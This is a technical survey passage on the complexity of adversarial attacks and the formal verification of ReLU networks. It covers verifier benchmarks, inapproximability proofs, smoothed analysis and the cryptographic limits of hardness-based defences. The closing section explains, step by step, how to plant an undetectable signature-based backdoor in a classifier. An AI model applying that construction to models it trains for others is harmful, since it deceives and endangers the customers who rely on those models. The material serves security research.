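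The verifier first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1 to avoid deciding every one. The constraints then allow h to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l), a straight line above the ReLU. This relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program. Its maximum is at least as high as the true one, so if it is too small to change the class, no adversarial example exists.

The two-ReLU network from the first section shows the effect of the radius. It has h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and score s = h₁ + 2h₂. The input is again (1, 0), and the output turns red when s reaches 4.

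| ε (L∞) | Range of x₁ + x₂ | Range of x₂ − x₁ | Unstable ReLUs | Relaxed maximum of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | −1.8 to −0.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 to 2.8 | −2.8 to 0.8 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 1.2 | −1.4 to 3.4 | −3.4 to 1.4 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 1.3 | −1.6 to 3.6 | −3.6 to 1.6 | 2 | 5.2 |

At radius 0.4 the network is linear throughout the ball, and at 0.9 the relaxation alone proves robustness. At 1.2 and 1.3 the relaxed maximum is above 4, which leaves the question open. The verifier then uses branch and bound:

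1. Choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one where it is active and one where it is inactive.
2. Compute a relaxed maximum for each case.
3. Discard every case in which this maximum is too small to change the class.
4. Look for an actual adversarial example in the remaining cases, and stop if one turns up.
5. Otherwise split a remaining case again. If no case remains, the network is locally robust.

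At ε = 1.2, suppose the verifier splits on h₂. If h₂ is inactive, s equals h₁, which is at most 3.4, so the verifier discards this case without deciding whether h₁ is active. If h₂ is active, the relaxation still allows s = 4.5, so the verifier splits on h₁ as well. With both active, s = 3x₂ − x₁ is at most 3.8, and with only h₂ active, s is at most 2.8. No case reaches 4, which proves robustness. At ε = 1.3, the case with both active reaches 4.2 at (−0.3, 1.3), the adversarial example PGD missed when it started from (1, 0).

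*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Katz and colleagues' Reluplex also fits this scheme. Reluplex repeatedly repairs ReLU equations that its current solution violates, and splits a ReLU into two cases if it has repaired that ReLU too often. In the worst case, it keeps splitting until every activation pattern is a separate linear program, which again gives 2ᵏ linear programs.

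The verifier α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds for thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), instead of solving linear programs one at a time. It tightens the bounds by adjusting their slopes with gradient steps. Memory then becomes a practical limit. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification*, one layer of 262,144 ReLUs with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 GB for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds.

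### Why unstable ReLUs matter more than size

If 20 of a network's 10,000 ReLUs are unstable, an exact attack has to check at most about a million cases, but with 300 unstable ReLUs it could have to check 2³⁰⁰. The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the weights, the input and the radius, so the same network can be easy to verify at one radius and hard at another. This is why Bunel, Lu and colleagues built test sets with a range of radii for the same network. The number of unstable ReLUs is only a guide to running time. In the table above, both ReLUs are unstable at radii of 0.9 and 1.2, but only the radius of 1.2 requires a search, because it is closer to 1.25, the distance to the decision boundary.

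Anyone can change the number of unstable ReLUs without changing what the network computes. Suppose that a ReLU is always active and its output z ranges from 2 to 6. Then

z = 4 + ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z),

so two unstable ReLUs can replace the stable one. Doing this to ten ReLUs can multiply the number of cases by 1,024, though the network's output is the same on every input in the ball. A benchmark called Relusplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rests on the same idea. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it turns stable ReLUs into unstable ones to produce an equivalent network that is harder to verify.

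Training can make a network easier to verify. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues added a term to the training loss that encourages each ReLU's input to stay on one side of zero throughout the ball, which made the resulting networks several times faster to verify. Many later methods for certified training instead minimise an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, so that the network is easier to certify.

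### What verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on common hardware, with a time limit for each instance, which is a network together with a property to prove or refute. Many of the properties are about local robustness, and others are about controllers or power grids. The 2026 main track had 3,373 instances on 467 networks, including the following.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Average time limit |
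|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| 3SAT formulas, one hidden layer | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | about 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes |

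α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, on a machine with a single 24 GB GPU. It also came first in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tool in second place in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so an attacker who wants an exact solver doesn't need years of specialist work to get one.

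The people who propose benchmarks choose the instances, and they often remove the easiest ones or adjust the difficulty to fit the time limit, so the 94% is not an estimate for networks in general. A test by Konstantin Kaulen, included in the report by Ladner and colleagues, covers one kind of network more thoroughly. He ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers with certified training, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to finish on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5%.

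The failure rate varied widely. For a wide seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, 14.3% of runs timed out at ε = 2/255, compared with 1.3% for a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 8/255. The difference cannot come from size, and it cannot come from the radius alone because the two networks also have different weights.

Even the largest of these networks are small by current standards. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, put the limit of practical verification at a few million neurons. They also point out that most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, whereas deployed networks round after every operation, and this mismatch can invalidate a proof. Checking the program code itself is much harder. On 912 small test programs, with networks of at most 170,000 parameters, eight software verifiers gave correct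 verdicts 11% of the time on average and wrong ones 3% of the time.

### One computation for attack and certification

A complete verifier is also an exact attack, so a defender cannot make a network slow to attack exactly while keeping it quick to certify. Many unstable ReLUs slow down both.

Training for stable ReLUs speeds up both exact verification and exact attacks, which usually helps the defender on balance. Where the verifier proves robustness, no adversarial example exists within the radius it checked, so a fast exact attack does no harm. At other inputs, an attacker who knows the weights can find any adversarial example as quickly as the defender can.

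A defender could instead split stable ReLUs on purpose, as Relusplitter does, to make an exact attack take more computation. This also makes certification take more computation, and it does nothing against PGD. The new network computes the same function and has the same gradients except at the added switching points, so PGD follows the same path as before.

Simple attacks also do well on the competition's own instances. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with relaxed bounds, without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Some benchmarks exclude instances on which PGD succeeds, so these counts don't measure how often PGD works on ordinary networks. But most of the additional results from α,β-CROWN's more compute-intensive search were proofs, which only a defender needs.

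## Why approximate attacks are also hard in the worst case

For ReLU networks, even approximate attacks are hard in the worst case. This matters because an attacker rarely needs the nearest adversarial example, and one that is twice as far away may still look unchanged to a person. It also means that a common explanation of why attacks succeed in practice, that exact attacks are NP-hard but approximate ones are easy, fails in the worst case. The explanation is plausible because many NP-hard problems do become easy once we accept an approximate answer.

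### A network on which approximation helps

The MAX-CUT problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible join vertices in different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, point out that a simple algorithm gets at least half of the maximum. Even assigning each vertex to a group at random gets half of all edges on average, because each edge has a probability of ½ of joining different groups.

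Soltanalian describes a ReLU network that encodes this problem. It has one input between 0 and 1 for each vertex and two ReLUs for each edge, which compute

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The output is the sum over all edges. It is convex in each input when the others are fixed, so moving an input to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the larger output never lowers it. The output therefore reaches its maximum at some corner of the box, and this maximum is the largest number of edges that a division can cut.

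Suppose the graph has 1,000 edges and the classifier changes class when the output reaches 450. A few random corners will almost certainly include an adversarial example. If the class changes only at the maximum, the attacker has to solve MAX-CUT exactly. So the common explanation, that a little tolerance makes a hard attack easy, is right for this network.

### What an approximate attack has to guarantee

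Let r₀ be the decision boundary distance. An algorithm approximates it within a factor α if, for every network and input, it returns a number r with

r₀ ≤ r ≤ α · r₀.

An exact algorithm has α = 1. An attack that always finds an adversarial example at distance at most α · r₀ meets the definition, because the distance to that example can serve as r. A certifier returns a radius guaranteed to contain no adversarial examples. If that radius is always at least r₀/α, multiplying it by α gives a valid r. Hardness of approximation therefore limits approximate attacks and approximate certificates equally.

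Letting α grow with the size of the network makes the task easier, but the guarantee still has to hold on every network. PGD may come very close to r₀ on a particular network without having such a guarantee.

### From set cover to the distance of an attack

Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the L1 distance to the decision boundary within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. The o(1) term shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of 0.99 ln n. The value of ln n grows slowly, from 6.9 at n = 1,000 to 13.8 at n = 1,000,000.

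The proof is a reduction from set cover. An instance of set cover consists of n elements and d sets of elements, and the task is to choose as few sets as possible so that every element is in at least one chosen set. The reduction builds a network as follows.

1. Give the network one input uⱼ for each set. The value 1 means that we choose the set, and 0 means that we do not.
2. Let δ = 1/d, and for each set compute tⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ − 1 + δ) − ReLU(δ − uⱼ). This is −δ at uⱼ = 0, stays at 0 between δ and 1 − δ, and is positive only when uⱼ exceeds 1 − δ.
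3. For each element i, let vᵢ be the largest tⱼ among the sets that contain i. It is positive exactly when at least one of those sets has an input above 1 − δ.
4. Let the output w be the smallest vᵢ. It is positive exactly when the sets with inputs above 1 − δ cover every element.
5. Attack the input at which every uⱼ is 0. There w = −δ, and an adversarial example is any input with w > 0.

ReLUs can compute maxima and minima, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

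An example is adversarial if and only if it raises the input for every set in some cover above 1 − δ. If the smallest cover has k sets, every adversarial example is at an L1 distance of more than k(1 − δ), and some are arbitrarily close to that distance. Since δ = 1/d, the decision boundary distance is k(1 − 1/d). Because d is known, approximating this distance within a factor α also approximates k within α.

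In an example with six elements and three sets, A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6} and C = {1, 2, 4, 5}, the smallest cover is A and B. Here δ is ⅓, so the distance to the decision boundary is 2 × ⅔ ≈ 1.33. The input (0.7, 0.7, 0) is an adversarial example at distance 1.4. A greedy attacker would start with C, the largest set, and still need both A and B. This gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) at distance 2.1, which is 50% farther than 1.4.

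Step 2 prevents the attacker from choosing half of a set. Weng and colleagues first give a simpler network for inputs that can only be 0 or 1. It uses one ReLU per element to test whether the chosen inputs add up to at least 1. With real inputs, two half-chosen sets would pass this test but count as only one set. The function tⱼ prevents this because an input of ½ contributes nothing.

The factor ln n comes from set cover. Dinur and Steurer proved in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) that approximating set cover within (1 − ε) ln n is NP-hard for every ε > 0. The greedy algorithm, which always picks the set with the most uncovered elements, finds a cover at most ln n + 1 times the minimum size. An attacker who read the sets off the weights could run this algorithm and get almost as close to the minimum as the theorem allows.

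### What n counts and which distances the proof covers

Weng and colleagues state the theorem for a network with n neurons, but in the proof n is the number of elements. The two numbers match in the simpler network for 0/1 inputs, which has one hidden ReLU per element. The network for real inputs also has two ReLUs per set and the ReLUs that compute maxima and minima.

Let N be the total number of ReLUs. If the number of sets is at most a fixed power of n, as in the standard hard instances, then N is at most nᶜ for some constant c, and ln N is at most c · ln n. In terms of N, the proof therefore rules out a factor of about (1/c) · ln N, which is still logarithmic but no longer has the constant 0.99.

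The strength of this result also depends on using the L1 norm. Under L2, raising k inputs to just above 1 − δ moves the input a distance of about √k · (1 − δ), so the same network gives hardness only up to a factor of about √(ln n). Under L∞, the network gives no hardness result, because raising every input to 1 is no larger a change than raising a single one. Raising them all always covers every element, so the distance is 1 − 1/d for every set-cover instance.

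Weng and colleagues also show that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm with this approximation guarantee can run in 2^(o(nᶜ)) steps, for some constant c between 0 and 1. Slightly more than polynomial time would therefore not be enough.

### Hardness for every factor

On the set-cover network, an attacker can always produce an adversarial example by setting every input to 1, so the only difficulty is keeping the distance small. On other networks, it is hard to find any adversarial example at all.

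In Wurm's clause-counting network, the centre has an adversarial example at L∞ distance at most ½ if the 3SAT formula is satisfiable, and none at any distance otherwise. An algorithm with any finite approximation guarantee could tell these two cases apart and so solve 3SAT.

A small addition to the network makes the distance to an adversarial example finite in every instance, so the argument does not rely on infinite distances. Let m be the number of clauses, choose a large number R, and add m · ReLU(z₁ − R) to the output, where z₁ is the first input. The new term is 0 unless z₁ exceeds R. Every instance now has an adversarial example, since raising z₁ to R + 1 changes the class. If the formula is unsatisfiable, however, no adversarial example is closer than R − ½.

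With R = 1,000,000, the attacker would have to distinguish a distance of at most 0.5 from one of at least 999,999.5. Approximation within a factor of a million is therefore NP-hard, as it is for any larger constant, because writing down a larger R takes only a few more digits. The argument also works for L1 and L2. A satisfying corner is n/2 from the centre under L1 and √n/2 under L2, where n is now the number of variables, and a larger R compensates for these distances.

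### Approximating the highest score

PGD tries to raise a score within a fixed ball rather than minimise a distance, so the more natural question is how closely an algorithm can approximate the maximum of a network's output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella showed in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) that approximating this maximum over a region with flat sides is NP-hard within any factor.

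Froese and colleagues extended the result to networks with few inputs. The network from their coloured-graph reduction has k inputs, one for each colour, and its score includes up to one point for each selected vertex and each edge between two selected vertices. For k = 10, the maximum score is 10 + 45 = 55 if the graph contains ten vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other, and at most 54 otherwise.

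Subtracting 54 from the output turns these values into 1 and at most 0. An algorithm that approximates the maximum within a factor of 1,000 must return a positive number in the first case and cannot in the second, so it decides whether the group exists. Accepting an approximate maximum therefore does not reduce the exponential dependence on the input dimension. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, enumerating the linear pieces is still essentially the best approach.

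The "any factor" result is weaker than it sounds because it depends on where zero lies. Before the subtraction, the values 54 and 55 differ by less than 2%, so only a very accurate approximation could reliably separate the two cases. The result shows that deciding whether the maximum is positive is hard. Zero is the right threshold for an attack because the sign of the score determines the class.

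Certifiers often use a network's Lipschitz constant as a shortcut, but it is also hard to approximate. This constant, L, is the greatest rate at which the network's output can change. If the score is s below the threshold, no adversarial example lies within s/L of the input, so a good estimate of L would give a certificate with little computation. However, approximating L within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. To prove this, Froese and colleagues pass the output of a hard network through one more ReLU. The new network is constantly 0, with L = 0, unless the original output is positive somewhere. They also found that an algorithm can compute the Lipschitz constant for the L1 norm in polynomial time if the network's architecture makes it convex in the input.

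### Whether small changes destroy the hard instances

The difference between 54 and 55 suggests another way to save the common explanation. Perhaps the networks that are hard to attack depend on weights that fit together exactly, and changing those weights slightly would make the networks easy to attack. Trained networks have no such exact fit, so the hardness results would be irrelevant to them.

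The simplex method is a similar case. This algorithm for linear programs is usually fast but takes exponential time on certain contrived instances. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 with smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses any instance, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and we average the running time over the noise alone. For the simplex method, this average is polynomial whatever instance the adversary chooses.

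Soltanalian's technical report of July 2026 shows that, under a standard assumption, exact verification of ReLU networks has no such guarantee. The proof again starts from a formula with three literals per clause, but uses only four ReLUs for each clause. A literal's value ℓ is either xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ. Three of the ReLUs compute ReLU(ℓ − ½), one for each literal, and each has output weight ⅔. The fourth computes ReLU(L − ⅓), where L is now the average value of the three literals, and has output weight −1.

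| True literals in the clause | From the three literal ReLUs | From the fourth ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

On true/false inputs, each satisfied clause thus adds ⅓ to the output. Suppose we move the inputs away from a true/false assignment, each by at most ½. Each occurrence of a variable in the formula then lowers the output by a third of the distance that the variable has moved. An unsatisfied clause can add back at most what its own three literals subtract, and a satisfied clause already contributes its maximum of ⅓, so the move never raises the output. The maximum over the box is therefore exactly (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

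Soltanalian checked this formula on 18 random instances with up to 47 clauses. A mixed-integer solver found the same maxima, with differences below 10⁻¹⁴.

### A gap that grows with the formula

An ordinary reduction from 3SAT would rely on the difference between u = 0 and u = 1, which changes the maximum by only ⅓ however large the network is. Soltanalian instead uses a 2001 theorem by Johan Håstad, which shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied, even if we know that the formula is one of the two kinds.

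The maximum is then either m/3 or at most 3m/10. The threshold for an adversarial example is halfway between these values, at 19m/60, which leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. For m = 960, the maximum is either 320 or at most 288, the threshold is 304, and the margin is 16.

| Quantity | Value for m = 960 |
|---|---|
| ReLUs, including one that serves a technical purpose | 3,841 |
| Weights and biases | at most 13,444 |
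| Maximum output, satisfiable formula | 320 |
| Maximum output, at least a tenth unsatisfied | at most 288 |
| Threshold | 304 |
| Margin on each side | 16 |

The box of all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1 is the L∞ ball of radius ½ around its centre, where the output is −160. The question is therefore whether the classifier is locally robust at the centre.

A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability ⅞, so without any search it gives this network an average output of 280, or 87.5% of the maximum. The attacker needs an output above 304, which means satisfying more than 95% of the clauses. No polynomial-time attack can always reach 95% when the formula is satisfiable, unless P = NP.

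### Adding the noise

The noise is Gaussian and independent for each weight and bias, with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). The original values all lie between −1 and 1. Soltanalian then clips the noisy values to the range from −2 to 2 and rounds them to a fine grid, so that the verifier receives ordinary fractions.

We can bound how far the output moves by multiplying the size of each parameter's change by the greatest influence that parameter can have on the output, and adding up the results. An incoming weight or bias of a hidden ReLU has an influence of at most 2, and an outgoing weight has an influence of at most ⅔. For m = 960, the influences add up to at most 21,285 and the average size of a change is about 0.0004, so the bound averages about 8.3. Because the bound is a sum of thousands of independent terms, it is seldom far from its average and is almost always below the margin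 of 16. Whenever it is below 16, the noisy network has the same correct answer as the original.

Soltanalian's bound on the probability that the noise changes the answer is e^(−m/8), which is about 8 × 10⁻⁵³ for m = 960. The bound is deliberately loose, so the real probability is smaller.

This argument depends on the proportional gap. With formulas that differ by a single clause, the margin would be 1/6 for every m, far below 8.3. Soltanalian illustrates this with networks made of identical blocks of eight clauses. As the network grows from one block to 128, the noise level at which the bound protects the answer half of the time stays near 0.0011 with a proportional gap, but falls from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one clause in the whole network is unsatisfied.

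The answer can stay the same under much more noise than the bound covers. At a standard deviation of 0.042, about 86 times the level in the theorem, a single block gave the same answer 69.5% of the time and a network of 128 blocks did so 99.1% of the time. But at 0.063, the noise systematically shifted the maxima in one direction, and adding blocks no longer made the answer reliable. These experiments test only whether noise changes the answer. The networks in them are easy to verify because each block has only three inputs and is independent of the others.

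### From a fast verifier to NP in BPP

BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most ⅓ on every instance. This error is acceptable because repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes it as small as we like.

Suppose some exact verifier ran in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network. Then the following randomised algorithm would solve Håstad's problem.

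1. Turn the formula into a network with at least 64 clauses, by copying the formula if necessary.
2. Add the noise.
3. Run the verifier, but stop it after 100 times its expected running time.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if the verifier reports an adversarial example, and "not satisfiable" otherwise.

The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1%, since otherwise its average running time would be higher than assumed. Approximating Gaussian noise on a computer adds at most another 1% to the error. The total error is well below ⅓, so an NP-hard problem, and therefore all of NP, would lie in BPP. Unless NP ⊆ BPP, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network.

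Soltanalian, the sole author, acknowledges making substantial use of large language models to explore the proof and draft the text. That is a reason to check the proof carefully, but its central steps are short and elementary, and the only deep result it uses is Håstad's established theorem.

### Why none of this describes typical networks

In Soltanalian's model, the adversary still chooses the network, and the noise only moves it to a nearby point. Wurm describes the noise as a step that happens once, before the verifier starts. The verifier then faces the usual question about a network with known weights. The theorem therefore shows that hard networks are surrounded by other hard networks, but not that training ever leads to one of these regions. Soltanalian explicitly leaves open the possibility that margins produced by training, or a small number of unstable ReLUs, make verification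 fast.

A worst-case theorem also does not prevent good approximations on particular networks. In the same paper as their inapproximability theorem, Weng and colleagues present fast certificates that came within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact distance on small image classifiers, but they are not guaranteed to be as close on other networks.

Accepting a larger perturbation or a lower score can make an attack easy on some networks but leave it NP-hard on others, so approximation alone cannot explain why practical attacks succeed. The explanation has to involve the networks people train in practice and how much slack those networks leave an attacker.

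## Why NP-hardness alone does not make a system secure

An NP-hardness theorem guarantees that hard instances exist, but a system is secure only if the instances it actually uses are hard. The argument from hardness to security therefore needs its third premise, that attacks fail on the deployed network. Taken literally, this premise is false for any network that has an adversarial example, because a short program that prints the example is an efficient attack on that instance. The attacker may have no way of finding this program, but in complexity theory an efficient attack only has to exist.

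A secret key has the same problem, since some short program prints it. Cryptographers therefore choose the key at random and ask how often an attacker who doesn't know it succeeds. Premise 3 likewise needs to assume average-case hardness instead of worst-case hardness.

### Worst-case and average-case hardness

A problem is hard in the worst case if every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some instances, but these may be so rare that they never arise in practice.

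Average-case hardness concerns a problem together with a probability distribution over its instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, concentrate on samplable distributions, from which a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can draw instances. A problem is hard on average if every polynomial-time algorithm has a noticeable probability of failing on an instance drawn from the distribution. The same distribution must therefore be hard for every algorithm, whereas in worst-case hardness the hard instances can differ from one algorithm to another.

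Leonid Levin defined the opposite notion, "easy on average", in 1986. An algorithm meets his definition if the probability that it needs more than t steps is at most p(n)/tᵟ, for some polynomial p and some constant δ > 0. With p(n) = n² and δ = ½, for example, at most one instance in n takes more than n⁶ steps. A few instances may still take exponential time.

A system is secure only if attacks on it almost always fail. Adi Shamir pointed out in 1979 that an attack can be extremely slow on a third of all keys and fast on the rest. Its expected running time is then enormous, yet it breaks two keys out of three. He suggested judging an attack by, say, the 1% of keys on which it is fastest. The modern definition of a one-way function is stricter still. Such a function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. For every polynomial-time attacker who receives f(x) for a random n-bit x, and every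 constant c, the probability of finding an input with that output is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. Encryption and digital signatures are impossible unless one-way functions exist.

### Random 3SAT

3SAT is NP-complete, but most random formulas with few clauses per variable are easy to solve. We draw a random formula by fixing the number of variables and clauses, then choosing each clause at random from all possible ones. Experiments put a threshold at about 4.26 clauses per variable, below which almost every large formula is satisfiable and above which almost none is. When Bogdanov and Trevisan wrote their survey, researchers had proved that any threshold lies between 3.51 and 4.51. The lower bound comes from algorithms that find satisfying assignments for most formulas up to that ratio.

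Far below the threshold, a simple rule is enough. If a variable appears only negated or only unnegated, it can be set to make all its clauses true. Those clauses are then deleted, and the process repeats. For a large formula with one clause per variable, a short calculation shows that about 47% of the clauses are left after one round, 21% after two, 7% after three and 1% after four. A few more rounds almost always delete the rest.

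Well above the threshold, "unsatisfiable" is almost always the right answer, but proving it for a particular formula is difficult. The best algorithm in the survey can do so only when a formula with n variables has more than about n^1.5 clauses, or about a million for 10,000 variables. For formulas with noticeably fewer clauses, resolution proofs, a standard kind, are usually longer than any polynomial in n. Nobody has proved that random 3SAT is hard for all algorithms, even assuming P ≠ NP.

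Wurm's clause-counting construction turns these formulas into networks. At one clause per variable, almost every network has an adversarial example near the centre, and an attacker can find it by reading the clauses off the weights and applying the simple rule. At ten clauses per variable, almost every network is robust, but the defender has the difficult task of proving it.

### What cryptographers learned

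In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. They suggested that NP-complete problems might provide its security.

Two years later, Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a system based on the knapsack (or subset-sum) problem: given a list of numbers and a total, find which of the numbers add up to the total. The problem is NP-complete in general, but it is easy when each number is larger than the sum of all those before it. Merkle and Hellman's idea was to disguise an easy list as a hard one. A tiny example shows how:

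1. The receiver chooses the easy list 2, 3, 7, 14, the factor 11 and the modulus 31, and keeps them all secret.
2. The receiver multiplies each number by 11 and takes the remainder after division by 31. The resulting list, 22, 2, 15, 30, is the public key.
3. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sender adds the first, third and fourth numbers and transmits 67.
4. The receiver multiplies 67 by 17, which undoes the factor 11, and takes the remainder after division by 31. This gives 23.
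5. Working down from the largest secret number, the receiver finds 23 = 14 + 7 + 2, and so recovers 1, 0, 1, 1.

In 1982, Shamir found a polynomial-time attack on the basic version of this system. The attack looks for any factor and modulus, not necessarily the receiver's own, that turn the public list back into an easy one. The general knapsack problem is still NP-complete, but that never implied that the lists used as public keys, which were all disguised easy lists, were hard.

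Proving that breaking the system itself is NP-hard does not guarantee security. Lempel (1979) and Even and Yacobi (1980) described a system for which an attack that worked for every key would solve an NP-complete problem, but Bogdanov and Trevisan recount that an efficient attack breaks it for almost every key.

A function can be NP-hard to invert in the worst case but easy to invert for almost all random inputs. For example, let f take a 3SAT formula and an assignment, and return the formula with "true" if the assignment satisfies it and "false" if it doesn't. Inverting a "true" output means finding a satisfying assignment, which is NP-hard in the worst case. But if the formula has 100 random clauses, a random assignment satisfies them all with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. Otherwise the output is "false", and we can invert it by choosing any assignment that violates one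 clause.

### From NP-hardness to one-way functions

Nobody has constructed a one-way function whose security follows from P ≠ NP, or from the slightly stronger assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. The usual way to prove this for a function f would be to give a reduction that solves every instance of 3SAT with the help of any program that inverts f on most inputs. There is evidence that this kind of proof cannot work.

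The obstacle is easiest to see when f is a permutation, so that every output comes from exactly one input. Suppose a deterministic reduction uses the inverses of certain outputs to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. A transcript of the reduction lists those outputs and their inverses, and anyone can check each inverse by applying f. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the transcript is a short proof of that. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof, so NP would equal coNP, which most theorists think is false.

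The argument is harder when an output can come from many inputs, because different inverting programs can then give different answers. Akavia and colleagues extended it in 2006 to all one-way functions, but only for non-adaptive reductions, which fix all their questions before receiving any answers. Such a reduction from an NP-complete problem would imply AM = coAM. This is a counterpart of NP = coNP for short interactive proofs, and most theorists reject it too. In 2003, Bogdanov and Trevisan had found a similar obstacle to basing the average-case hardness of any NP problem, under any samplable distribution, on NP-hardness. Adaptive reductions remain possible, as do reductions that examine the inverting program's code.

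Some cryptography does rest on the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai constructed a random problem that is at least as hard as approximating the shortest vector in any lattice. However, the lattice problems behind such systems belong to both NP and coNP, so they are unlikely to be NP-hard.

### What a classifier defence would have to prove

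A defence that claims security from computational hardness therefore needs the following:

1. a way to sample networks, such as a training procedure with its random choices;
2. a distribution of inputs for the attacker to start from;
3. a class of attackers, with limits on their computation and a statement of what they know;
4. a proof that each of these attackers fails on nearly all samples.

If N is the sampled network and x the sampled input, every attacker A in the class must satisfy

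Pr[A(N, x) is an adversarial example within ε of x] ≤ δ

for some very small δ. The NP-hardness theorems supply only part of this.

| Requirement | Supplied by the NP-hardness theorems | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of networks | One network for each formula | Probabilities, and any connection with training |
| Distribution of inputs | One input, the centre of a cube | The inputs that users submit |
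| Class of attackers | All polynomial-time algorithms that know the weights | Nothing, apart from the stronger assumption needed for randomised attackers |
| Proof of failure | If P ≠ NP, each attacker fails on some instance | Failure on nearly all samples |

Marro and Lombardi left the average case open because analysing it would require assumptions about the training distribution, and because proofs are very hard to obtain except in special cases. Some of these cases favour the attacker. Marro and Lombardi cite a 2019 result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that gives exact polynomial-time attacks on classifiers trained on product distributions, where the input coordinates are independent. Theorems on networks with random weights also favour the attacker. Soltanalian's noise only produces networks close to one that an adversary has chosen.

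If a one-way function f exists, we can meet all four requirements with an artificial classifier. We draw a random x, compute y = f(x), and write the condition f(z) = y as a 3SAT formula, using standard methods that work for any efficiently computable f. We then build the clause-counting network for this formula and use its centre as the input. Rounding any adversarial example gives a satisfying assignment, which contains an input that f maps to y. An attacker who often found adversarial examples could therefore often invert f. But this classifier isn't useful, because it puts everything in class 0 except satisfying assignments and points close to them.

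### Planted adversarial examples

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to add such a puzzle to a useful classifier. In its scenario, a dishonest company trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key that lets it change the classification of any input by slightly altering the input.

Their most general construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. The construction works as follows:

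1. Take any classifier, and treat one part of each input as a message and the other part as space for a signature.
2. Add a subnetwork that uses the public key to check whether the second part is a valid signature of the first.
3. If the signature is valid, override the original classification. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
4. To attack an input, sign the message part and write the signature into the other part.

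A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, so a 512-bit signature fits in the lowest bits of 512 of them. This changes each pixel by at most 1/255 of the full range, which nobody would notice.

The planted examples meet all four requirements. The random key gives a distribution over networks, the result holds for every input, and it covers every polynomial-time attacker without the secret key, even one that can read every weight. Finding any input on which the original and altered classifiers differ would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because it concerns average-case hardness.

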